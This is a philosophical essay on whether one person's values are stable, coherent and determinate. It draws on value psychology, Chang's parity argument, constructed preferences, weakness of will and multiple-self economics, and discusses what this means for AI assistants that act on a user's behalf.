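# Whether One Person's Values Form a Stable and Determinate Whole

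## What it means for one person's values to be stable and determinate

People often talk as if everyone had a set of values, such as caring most about honesty or putting family before work. Psychologists measure values with surveys, economists infer rankings from choices, and philosophers ask what would make it true that someone values one thing more than another. One person's values form a stable and determinate whole if there are facts about what that person values, and how they rank those things, that are steady enough over time and definite enough for someone else to find out and act on. Disagreement between people or cultures is a separate matter. Whether people have such values now matters in practice because companies sell AI assistants that act for individual users.

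A firm in Vancouver offers Maya, an imaginary structural engineer in Leeds, a better job. At her desk on Tuesday, she ranks taking it first. On Sunday, at dinner with her father, who has Parkinson's disease, she ranks staying first. She has learned nothing new in between, and her father is no worse. On Monday a friend asks what yearly sum would make up for losing each option. Maya names £15,000 for the job in Vancouver and £25,000 for her life in Leeds. She puts a higher price on staying, yet when the friend asks a minute later which she would take, she says Vancouver. She also expects that three years abroad would make her care more about her work and less about living near her family.

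Now suppose the firm wants a reply by Friday, and Maya has told the AI assistant that handles her mail to answer in line with her values. Knowing that she hasn't made up her mind doesn't help the assistant much. She might have a ranking that she can't see clearly, a different ranking for each of two settings, or no ranking yet, and each case calls for a different reply.

### Values, preferences, desires and judgments

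A value is a lasting concern that a person treats as a guide across many situations. Maya's values include doing demanding work well and looking after her father. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as Vancouver over Leeds, that shows in a choice or a stated answer. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that operate websites, similarly treats preferences as situational expressions over the available options, and values as higher-order goals that someone has to interpret in context. For example, care for her father could lead Maya to stay, or to go and pay for a full-time nurse out of the larger salary.

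A desire is a felt pull towards something, often a brief one. An evaluative judgment is a belief about what is better. Maya can judge that staying would be better and feel no wish to stay. One participant in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) noticed this gap when looking at an AI's account of their values, and thought the AI might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want." Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use "preference" for the whole range, which they divide into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict at the same moment.

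According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract motivational goals that transcend situations. On this definition, a person who holds a value at work also holds it at home. The most influential version, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, distinguishes ten basic values, including achievement, security and benevolence. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals" that vary in importance and guide people's lives. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, usually concern specific actions, objects or situations.

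Schwartz advises survey designers to avoid items tied to a particular context. His example is a four-item scale that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item yielded more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item yielded more when inflation was high. Schwartz treats this as a fault in the scale, which is reasonable for someone who wants to measure basic values. But it means that designers drop items because answers to them change with circumstances, so choosing items to fit the definition of values produces some of the stability that the questionnaires find.

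Whether the order of importance among a person's values lasts for years is an empirical question, which repeated Schwartz-type surveys can test. But a fixed order would not settle what Maya should do on Friday. In Schwartz's account, most actions bear on several values at once, and each value's influence depends on how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the action, which affects how likely it is to come to mind. Going to Vancouver serves achievement and stimulation. Staying serves benevolence and conformity, under which Schwartz lists honoring parents. Dinner with her father could bring benevolence to mind without making it more important to her. Maya could therefore have stable values in Schwartz's sense and still rank the move differently on Tuesday and on Sunday.

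### Stability, coherence and determinacy

Maya's values are stable if measuring them again later gives much the same results. They are coherent if her rankings don't conflict. They are determinate if there is a fact about which of two options she values more, or whether she values them equally, even if no one can find it out. These properties are easy to confuse because the real Maya gives some reason to doubt all three. Three simpler versions of her show how they differ.

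Suppose that every January for ten years Maya ranks Vancouver above Leeds, Leeds above Manchester, and Manchester above Vancouver, all without hesitation. Her rankings are stable, and each one is determinate, but they are not coherent because no single ordering contains all three. Whichever city an assistant picked for her, she would rank another above it.

Or suppose that her rankings always fit together and she is never in doubt, but she puts work before family one year and family before work the next. Her values are coherent and determinate on any given day, but they aren't stable. An assistant could book her a flight based on what she values today, but should hesitate to commit her to a five-year contract.

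In the last version Maya has found Vancouver and Leeds hard to compare for ten years, always in the same way, and has never contradicted herself. One might think that she values them equally. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a test for this, the small-improvement argument, and Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, applies it to a choice between a job as a banker and a job as an artist, in which a higher salary for the banker need not settle the matter. For Maya, let *A* be the Vancouver job, *B* staying in Leeds, and *A+* the Vancouver job with an extra £2,000 a year. The argument, as Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets it out, then runs like this:

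1. *A* is neither better nor worse than *B*.
2. *A+* is better than *A*.
3. *A+* is not better than *B*.
4. If *A* and *B* were equally good, *B* could take the place of *A* in step 2, and *A+* would be better than *B*. That contradicts step 3, so *A* and *B* are not equally good.
5. So *A* is not better than *B*, not worse, and not equally good.

All the comparisons have to be in the same respect, such as how good a life each option would give Maya by her own standards. Otherwise the £2,000 might introduce a consideration that was irrelevant to the first comparison. If the premises hold, the two options are not truly tied, and there is no fact about which she values more. A decision theorist who requires a complete ranking would call this gap in Maya's rankings a defect of rationality, but no two of her rankings conflict.

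### Hidden facts and missing facts

One objection to premises 1 and 3 is that one option may be ahead for Maya even though she cannot tell which. Chang (2002) sorts the positions on this question in *The Possibility of Parity*. Epistemicists think that there is a true ranking in every hard case, even if nobody could ever determine it. Incomparabilists think that the options do not compare, so even someone who knew everything would find no ranking. A third group holds that "better" and "equally good" are vague, so in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is ahead. Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing alongside better, worse and equal. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) includes the choice between moving to a new country and staying put among its examples of possible parity.

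The epistemicist thinks there is a fact about which option Maya values more, but that it is hidden. The others think there is no such fact, though they disagree about what is true instead. If Chang is right, there is still something definite to know about how the two lives compare, and calling them incomparable would be misleading. Chang objects that if the vagueness theorists are right, hard choices become oddly easy, because it would always be rational to resolve them arbitrarily, for example by having the assistant flip a coin.

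Chang argues against the hidden ranking by imagining someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still finds neither dessert tastier. They can hardly be ignorant of which is tastier, because a person's own judgment, within a margin of error, settles how something tastes to them now. If the improvement might be too small to exceed that margin, more whipped cream can be added. Chang argues that the same holds for some more important choices, such as whether severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year would be worse by one's own standards.

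Maya has authority over how the prospect of Vancouver strikes her today, much less over what living there for three years would be like, and none over whether the firm will survive. Chang replies that in such cases a chooser needs practical certainty rather than knowledge, as when people are certain enough that they turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work. But Chang also grants that the required confidence rises with the stakes, so the reply is weakest for the choices people agonize over. The argument seems to me about right for tastes but unproven for careers. It is very plausible that some questions about what a person values more have no answer, which is enough to rule out the assumption that they all do.

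The difference matters in practice because better questions should bring answers closer together if the fact is hidden, but have nothing to uncover if there is no fact. Whether answers converge is not a conclusive test, though. Epistemicists allow that some facts will never be known, so answers that never converge don't prove that there is no fact. Answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to any underlying fact, for example because Maya remembers what she said on Tuesday and wants to be consistent.

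### Four views of the case

The latent-value view holds that people have definite values and that every measurement captures them with some error. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it an "article of faith" among researchers who study judgments of value that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning is a neutral way to elicit them. On this view, Maya's prices and her choice are two noisy readings of one underlying ranking. The view gains support if answers from different methods converge as the questioning improves, and if a pooled answer predicts her later behavior better than any single answer does. It loses support if methods keep disagreeing in the same direction among attentive, practiced people.

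Maya might instead have two definite rankings, one as an engineer and one as a daughter. On this context-indexed view, a person's values are definite but differ in a regular way by situation or role. People do attach conditions to their wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed written answers, averaging about 40 words, from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Respondents often separated what it should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". Each person wrote only once, so the answers cannot show whether the conditions would be the same a month later. If the view is right, Maya's ranking should change in the same way each time she moves between her desk and dinner. Shifts with no pattern would count against the view, as would answers at her desk that differ from one another as much as they differ from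 her answers at dinner.

However, a recurring swing would not defeat the latent-value view. Its defender can say that guilt regularly biases Maya's judgment at dinner, or that ambition regularly biases it at the desk. Since the data are the same either way, treating one of the settings as the source of error requires a further argument.

The construction view holds that many preferences did not exist until someone asked about them, and that people put them together in answering. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) defends this view for surveys that ask people to put a price on things like wetlands or clean air. It argues that survey designers should work as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, and not as archaeologists, who uncover one. One of its examples bears directly on Maya's £25,000. Researchers asked people how many times worse,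 or less bad, a death from a given cause was for society than a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger. Instead they were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol, with a correlation of 0.94 between the groups across 34 causes of death. The two groups ordered the causes consistently, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100. These are averages over different people, so they don't show what any one person had in mind, but they fit the idea that someone can have a firm sense of what is worse without having a price for it.

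Gregory and colleagues think that people have strong values for many things that no market sells, and that only the monetary form is missing. They expect prices to be easy for groceries, harder for cars and homes, and perhaps meaningless for wilderness. The construction view is therefore best supported if changing the format of a question moves answers a great deal for unfamiliar options and little for familiar ones. Rankings that people had formed before any questioning, and that held whatever the format, would be evidence against it.

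On the standard-relative view, the question of what Maya values has an answer only once someone chooses an elicitation or an idealization. An elicitation is a procedure for getting her to express her values. An idealization replaces what she wants now with what she would want under better conditions, such as full information or calm reflection. The view is tempting because Maya expects the move to change her. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's values only in ways that, among other things, those people endorse on reflection. But Maya might reflect on Friday and reject the woman she would become in Vancouver, while that woman might reflect three years later and be glad that she went. If equally careful procedures lead to different and lasting answers, and nothing further about Maya favors one of them, the standard-relative view is well supported. If every reasonable procedure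 leads to the same ranking, the view adds nothing, because the choice of standard doesn't affect the answer.

These views can each be true of different values in the same person. Maya's attachment to her father may be as definite and lasting as anything about her, while she made up the £25,000 figure on the spot because her friend wanted a number.

### Why designers of AI assistants need an answer

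AI companies' instructions to their assistants already use these distinctions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if it is reliance the person "would endorse on reflection". These considerations diverge in Maya's case, and the document leaves Claude to judge how to balance them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* advises models to work to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details.

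Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has mostly not addressed this question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They also report that 53% treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because the people classifying the papers agreed on this point only about half the time.

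A designer who treats preferences as a stand-in for values will have trouble with Maya, because she has stated several that conflict. Checking the assistant's guesses against her own account doesn't solve the problem. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* reports a moderate correlation, about 0.58, between an AI's predictions of people's values and their own ratings, but this measures accuracy only if the ratings are the right standard. Anyone building an assistant to serve a user's "authentic" values faces the same difficulty.

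What the assistant should do before Friday depends on which view is right about the move. On the latent-value view, it should question Maya in several ways and weigh her answers. On the context-indexed view, it should find out whether she sees the job as a question for her as an engineer, as a daughter or as both. On the standard-relative view, there is no answer to find until she says whether her present or her later verdict counts. If she has not yet formed a ranking, even a polite clarifying question will help to form it. "Do you want to accept the Vancouver offer?" and "Are you ready to leave your father?" are both fair questions about the same decision, and Maya may well answer yes to the first and no to the second.

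## What weakness of will shows about a person's values

Suppose Maya thinks it over and judges that staying in Leeds would be better, but on Friday she accepts an offer in Vancouver anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means intentionally doing one thing while judging another to be better. Akrasia makes it hard to tell what a person values, because the obvious evidence is what the person does and what the person sincerely judges, and here the two conflict.

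A more everyday case is an imaginary smoker, Daniel, who resolves on New Year's Day to quit, throws away his cigarettes and buys nicotine patches. On 9 January, a friend offers him a cigarette outside a pub. Daniel lights it, saying that it would be better not to. He means it, and nobody is pressing him. Does he value quitting more than the cigarette, or less?

### Can anyone knowingly choose the worse option?

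Socrates thought that nobody could be in Daniel's position. In Plato's *Protagoras*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, he takes on the popular opinion that knowledge is like a slave, which pleasure, love or fear can drag about. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, classes the argument as a reductio, which derives an absurdity from the opinion under attack, and takes its precise target to be the idea of knowingly giving in to pleasure. It goes roughly like this:

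1. Most people call a pleasure bad only when it brings greater pains later, such as disease or poverty, or costs them greater pleasures. They call surgery and military service good only because of the health or safety that follows. So by their own account the good is pleasure and the bad is pain.
2. They also think that people knowingly do bad things because pleasure overcomes them.
3. If pleasure and the good are the same, "the good" can replace "pleasure" in step 2. People then knowingly do bad things because the good overcomes them.
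4. This good must be smaller than the bad that comes with it, or they would have made no mistake. So "overcome" can only mean that they accept a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
5. Nobody willingly makes that trade, so they must have misjudged the amounts.

Socrates compares the error to one of eyesight. Things look larger when they are near, and Daniel's cigarette is a foot away while the lung disease is thirty years off. An art of measurement that corrects for distance would save him, and Plato has Socrates conclude that giving in to oneself is "nothing but ignorance". On this account, Daniel has one steady standard and has misapplied it. This is the latent-value view with a theory of what causes the error.

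The argument works only if there is just one kind of good. If Daniel wants company and calm as well as health, and these are not amounts of the same thing, then describing him as overcome by the good is odd but not absurd. Step 5 is also close to what Socrates set out to prove. His listeners agree that they pursue pleasure as a good, but it doesn't follow that they always pursue the larger amount.

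Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Before they are tempted, akratic people do not think they ought to act as they later do, so if ignorance explains the act, it must arise with the temptation. Aristotle therefore distinguishes several ways of knowing. People can know something without having it in mind. They can know a general rule, such as that dry food is good for everyone, but fail to register that the food in front of them is dry. Or they can have knowledge only in the way a drunk person does while reciting the verses of Empedocles. If Daniel is in that state, his remark outside the pub proves little, since he could be repeating it as an actor repeats a line.

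Aristotle ends up closer to Socrates than he began, because he grants that passion never overcomes knowledge in the full sense, only a person's perception of the particular case. But he doesn't think that weak-willed people have bad values. He compares them to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. The self-indulgent person pursues the same pleasures believing this is the right way to live, and so feels no regret. An observer could not tell the two apart from their actions alone, but might by seeing who regretted them afterwards.

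The comparison with drunkenness fits some cases badly. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined being at a formal dinner where the dessert has one segment for each diner, and helping himself to two. He might be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or lose control of himself. Austin remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Aristotle leaves some room for this by separating impetuous people, who never stop to deliberate, from people who deliberate and then don't stand by the result. But he still likens them all to people who are asleep or drunk, and nothing in Austin's behavior suggests either condition.

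### Davidson's three principles

In 1970 Donald Davidson gave the problem the form in which most philosophers now discuss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument in detail. Davidson found three principles almost impossible to deny:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, then they will do *a* if they intentionally do one of them.
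- **P2.** If someone judges *a* to be better than *b*, they want to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** Akratic actions exist.

Daniel judges refusing the cigarette better than smoking it. By P2, he therefore wants to refuse more than he wants to smoke, and by P1 he will refuse if he intentionally does either. Yet he intentionally smokes, as P3 allows. The principles seem to contradict one another.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgment, conditional and unconditional. Daniel starts with judgments tied to particular reasons. Given the damage to his lungs, refusing is better; given how calming it would be, smoking is better. These don't conflict, just as there is no contradiction if the murder weapon points to Colonel Mustard while his alibi points away from him. Daniel then judges that, given all the considerations he thinks relevant, refusing is better. This judgment is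 still conditional, because it relates the option to a body of reasons. Similarly, Hercule Poirot can notice that all his evidence points to Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it. To reach an unconditional, or "all-out", judgment, Daniel has to take one more step and conclude that refusing is better, full stop.

P1 and P2 connect action only with all-out judgments, whereas Davidson defines akrasia as acting against the judgment that takes everything into account. So Daniel can judge that his reasons, taken together, favor refusing, fail to draw the all-out conclusion, and smoke, without any of the principles being false. He breaks Davidson's principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons, but he doesn't contradict himself. He has a reason for smoking but none for letting it prevail over his better reasons for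 refusing, and to that extent he can't make sense of what he is doing.

Davidson did not think that akrasia is always a matter of appetite defeating duty. In one of his examples, a man has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, since his teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep. Then he gets up and brushes them. The habit of doing what he ought to do overrides his considered view, so we cannot assume that the more respectable option is always the one a person values.

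If Davidson is right, Daniel has two rankings at once. One rests on all his reasons and puts refusing first, while the other matches his act and puts the cigarette first. But many philosophers think Davidson has left out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and far into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend suggests that Sam must somehow think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of a conclusion, as Poirot might. If a case like Sam's is possible, someone can make an all-out judgment in favor of one option and want another more, so P2 is false.

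Alfred Mele accepts this, and explains that the pull of a desire can be out of proportion to the value a person places on its object, for example when a reward is close at hand. This is Socrates' point about nearness, except that for Mele nearness distorts Daniel's motivation, while his judgment can stay accurate. Some philosophers go further. In *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, Henden reports that a very common response to the problem is to hold that free, deliberate action need not correspond to any positive evaluation, though he thinks the usual support for this is weaker than it looks. The weaker the link between action and evaluation, the less Daniel's act shows about his values, and the harder it is to say how he differs from someone acting under compulsion.

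### Does the act or the judgment show what Daniel values?

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to give oneself a command, and that to accept a command sincerely is to carry it out if one can. On this view, if Daniel could have refused, he did not really judge refusing to be better. He must have meant that doctors and other respectable people would think so. Economists who use revealed preference, reading a person's ranking off their choices, reach much the same conclusion without Hare's theory of language.

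This is partly right, because it is easy to say that one wants to quit, and some smokers surely say it because others expect it. But Daniel's choices conflict with one another. He also chose to throw away a packet he had paid for and to spend money on patches. Judged only by his choices, he ranked quitting first on 1 January and smoking first on 9 January, so we need something besides choices to say which ranking is his.

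Addiction makes a person's behavior even weaker evidence of their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a disagreement between Nick Heather, who regards addiction as a special kind of akrasia, and Edmund Henden, who does not. Henden points out that cues a person hasn't consciously noticed can set off a relapse, and that addicts may keep using a drug they no longer enjoy while keenly aware of the harm. Many also try to stop with an effort that would be expected to succeed at most other things. If Daniel is like this, his smoking shows how strong the habit is but very little about how he ranks his health.

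Those who side with the judgment have to explain what makes it more truly Daniel's than the craving. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, appeals to desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. So it isn't enough to want to have a desire. The person must also want to act on it, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

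He then compares two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always end up taking the drug. One hates the addiction and struggles against it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also feel torn, but doesn't care which desire wins. The unwilling addict has taken a side, because he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Daniel resembles the unwilling addict, which would explain why it seems wrong to infer from the cigarette alone that he values smoking more.

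But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have any special authority. Daniel could be as careless about his second-order desires as the wanton is about first-order ones, and adding a third order only raises the same question. Watson (1975) makes this objection in *Free Agency* and distinguishes wanting from valuing instead. A losing squash player may want to smash the racket into an opponent's face without thinking that there is anything good about doing so. For Watson, people's values show in what they would judge worth pursuing in a cool and honest moment, which may differ from what moves them to act. On this view, Daniel values quitting, however often he smokes.

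According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt later agreed that the notion of a desire being one's own cannot explain what it is to value something. It is also hard to see, according to the paper, how his account could extend from desires to beliefs, since wanting to have a belief hardly makes it one's own. Watson faces the same difficulty, at least if evaluative judgments are a kind of belief. For example, Daniel might have taken his opinion of smoking from his mother or a poster at the clinic without ever making it his own in any sense that matters.

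### Huckleberry Finn and the wiser act

In some cases the person's judgment seems to be at fault. Aristotle gives an example from Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. Odysseus has persuaded the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus abandons the plan because lying pains him. If akrasia meant giving up any conclusion at all, this would be a good form of it. Aristotle decides that it isn't akrasia, because Neoptolemus acted from a noble pleasure in telling the truth.

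Modern philosophers usually discuss Huckleberry Finn, whom Jonathan Bennett brought into the debate in 1974. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. When the chance comes, he protects Jim and thinks he has done wrong. Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that Huck's judgment is a poor guide because it rests mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and leaves out his affection for Jim. Nomy Arpaly makes a similar argument about Emily, who has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but whenever she reconsiders she discounts all this and decides to carry on. Arpaly holds that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief." If Emily quits one day on impulse, Arpaly thinks she acts rationally, because quitting conflicts with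 that one belief but fits many more of her beliefs and desires.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that people who act against their own conclusions reason badly, even when things turn out well. This may be right about rationality, and McIntyre later gave it more weight. But it has little bearing on what Huck and Emily value, because someone can reason badly and still act in a way that expresses what they care about most.

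If Arpaly is right about Emily, one can ask of any akratic person whether the act or the judgment fits better with everything else about them. For Daniel the answer is probably the judgment, which fits with the patches, the discarded packet and, if he is like most people who break a resolution, his mood the next day. This seems a better test than always favoring one or the other, but it needs a lot of information, and the conclusion can change as more comes in, as it may with Huck. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw, particularly given its final part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate game of rescuing Jim, which keeps Jim locked up far longer than necessary. A reader who considers this too may be less sure how much Huck's loyalty to Jim outweighs his other concerns.

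The test also requires some way of weighing the parts of a person's life against one another. Suppose Daniel met most of his friends over cigarettes, and his smoking breaks are the only calm part of his day. Whether quitting fits him better then depends on how much friendship and calm matter to him compared with health, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

### Broken resolutions and shifting judgments

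So far Daniel has kept his opinion that it would be better not to smoke. He might instead decide, as his friend holds out the packet, that one cigarette won't matter and that spring is a better time to quit. Then he isn't akratic, because he does what he now judges best, but Richard Holton argued in 1999 that this is still weakness of will. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed to resist inclinations that a person expects to feel later, and weakness of will is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of those inclinations. A runner who resolves to run five miles is weak-willed if she stays at home out of the laziness that the resolution was meant to overcome, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg.

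Holton thinks that temptation often works by changing people's judgments. In support, his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) draws on experiments by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children waiting for a larger reward came to value it less. These experiments make the idea plausible, but they show little about how common such shifts are, among adults trying to give up smoking, for example. If the shifts are common, Socrates was partly right to deny that people knowingly choose the worse option. Much of what looks like such a choice may be a brief change of mind that happens because the reward is near and reverses when it is gone.

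The shift makes it harder to find out what Daniel values than open conflict would. His act and his judgment now agree, so anyone who interviewed him at the pub would notice no conflict. The disagreement is between what he judges on 9 January and what he judged on 1 January, and will probably judge again on the 10th. As with Maya's dinners, the change alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong. His judgment outside the pub is brief, but he might be noticing something there that he forgets over breakfast, such as how much he misses these evenings. Some economists model people like him as having more than one self.

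In 2006, McIntyre drew on Holton's distinction to argue that if akrasia is always a grave failure of rationality, people who are about to break a resolution can escape the charge by first talking themselves out of their judgment. She thought it usually better to give in and stay clear-headed about one's reasons. Doing so also leaves better evidence of a person's values. If Daniel smokes and admits that it's a mistake, his admission shows how he ranks the options, but if he persuades himself that spring is a better time to quit, that evidence is lost, at least for the evening.

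### Conflict is not the same as having no answer

Akrasia in the strict sense requires a definite judgment, because someone who has no view on whether it would be better to smoke can't act against that view. Daniel's case therefore doesn't show that there is no fact about what he values. Maya, by contrast, ranked Vancouver first at her desk and Leeds first at dinner, and may not have made up her mind at all. Cases of akrasia show that a person can have a settled ranking and be moved by something else, so they give almost no support to the construction view.

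There are facts about what Daniel judges best outside the pub, which desire moved him, and which desire he wants to act on, but there may be no fact about which of these counts as what he values. Frankfurt, Watson and Hare could know all three facts and still disagree about him. On the standard-relative view, a natural explanation is that each of them has chosen a different standard and nothing about Daniel makes one of them correct. This explanation is least convincing for people like the unwilling addict, where everything except the drug-taking supports the same answer, and most convincing for the version of Daniel whose friendships depend on smoking. Even in his case, the disagreement doesn't prove that no fact exists, because philosophers may not yet have the right theory of valuing.

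If Hare claims that nobody who is able to refuse ever acts against a sincere judgment, one coherent invented case of someone who does is a serious problem for the claim. But whoever invents the case decides that the judgment is sincere and that the person could have done otherwise, and both would be in doubt with a real smoker. Davidson was certain that akratic actions happen, but he wrote that "there is no proving such actions exist". Invented cases also can't show how often such actions happen.

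Philosophers' intuitions also don't always match other people's. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concede that Holton had done no real empirical work to support his claims about the ordinary notion. Mele concluded from surveys that ordinary speakers apply the phrase to people who act against their judgment as well as to those who break resolutions. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton himself became less sure. Surveys like these can settle what people mean by "weak-willed", but Daniel might be weak-willed on any definition and still value quitting more than anything else he did that week.

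To find out what Daniel values, an observer would have to follow him over a longer period than a philosopher's example covers, and see whether he goes back to the patches and what he says about the cigarette once he is home. But if he buys patches every Monday and cigarettes every Friday for twenty years, and means what he says on both days, another year of watching is unlikely to help. The observer would have to decide whether "what Daniel values" refers to his Monday judgment, his Friday judgment, or whichever he would stand by after looking back over all twenty years.

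## Economic models that treat one person as several selves

Economists came to Daniel's problem through saving. Many people plan to put money aside next month and then spend it, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it. The answer depends on how the person discounts, meaning how much less a benefit counts the further off it is. Suppose that in 1956 someone divides their spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1957 they will confirm the division only if they still give the two years the same relative weight. Strotz proved that this holds for all dates only if the weight on future benefits shrinks at a constant rate, as in compound interest. He suspected that most people start life with a different pattern that overvalues whatever is close, so they can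 revise one plan after another without learning anything new.

### A reversal in numbers

The formula that economists now use most for this pattern has two parameters, beta and delta. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, write it for a series of rewards *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which arrive today, tomorrow and on later days:

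*U* = *u*(*x*₀) + β[δ*u*(*x*₁) + δ²*u*(*x*₂) + δ³*u*(*x*₃) + …]

Here *u* is the value a person gets from a reward when it arrives. Delta represents ordinary patience and reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each further day of delay. Beta reduces the value of every delayed reward once, by the same proportion however long the delay. The formula gives Strotz's consistent case if beta is 1, and what economists call present bias if beta is below 1.

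Let beta be 0.7 and delta 1, and let *u* equal the amount. Today someone compares 100 tomorrow with 130 in two days. Neither is immediate, so the first is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the second 0.7 × 130 = 91, and the person prefers the 130. When tomorrow comes, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, while the 130 still counts as 91, so the person now prefers the 100. Both rankings come from the same formula with the same parameters, so it isn't obvious whether the person's preferences changed overnight.

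Strotz described two strategies for people who see the reversal coming. One is precommitment, which means making the later choice impossible or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, the person would give up almost 30 of the later payment for a lock that guaranteed the rest, since 0.7 × 100 is 70, the value of the smaller reward. Strotz took his nine-month salary in twelve monthly parts, although he could have used the interest. He thought people did not make such arrangements more often because they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities and like to keep their options open.

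The other strategy, consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that one will follow. Suppose the person is also offered 80 today. People who trust their own plans turn it down, because they expect to get the 130, which is worth 91 to them. The next day they take the 100. People who know they will take the 100 see waiting as worth only 70, so they accept the 80. Someone who understands the problem but has no way to lock in a plan can therefore end up with the smallest of the three payments.

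### What the selves are supposed to be

Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", meaning the same person at successive dates, each applying the same discounting pattern from that date. He didn't divide the mind into parts. In his account, the impatient pattern is the "true" discount function, and parents and society teach people to act on a steadier one. Sometimes this training changes people's tastes. Sometimes it changes only their behavior, and binges and extravagances are then moments when the original pattern returns. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that a lapse hides what a person really wants.

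Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked mostly on bargaining and arms control, studied how people use the tactics of conflict on themselves, a subject he called egonomics. Some smokers carry no cigarettes and have to beg for them. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), Schelling thought that such people behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* leaves open whether such behavior can be reconciled with the idea of a consumer with reasonably stable values.

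A person's preferences can change over the day without causing this kind of conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that people like different foods at breakfast and at dinner, but at breakfast they are content to let their dinner tastes decide dinner. The conflict begins when people want to frustrate a preference they know they will have. A traveler who expects to want the late movie might book a hotel room with a television, while another might pay extra for a room without one for the same reason. This distinction is a useful test of the context-indexed view. If Maya were only an engineer at work and a daughter on Sundays, her two roles would not have to conflict. But the job in Vancouver is a single decision, and she would decide it one way as an engineer and the other way as a daughter.

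Schelling at first says only that people act "as if" two selves took turns in command. By the end of his argument he is less sure that the "as if" is needed, and wonders whether differences in body chemistry might literally produce different individuals in one body.

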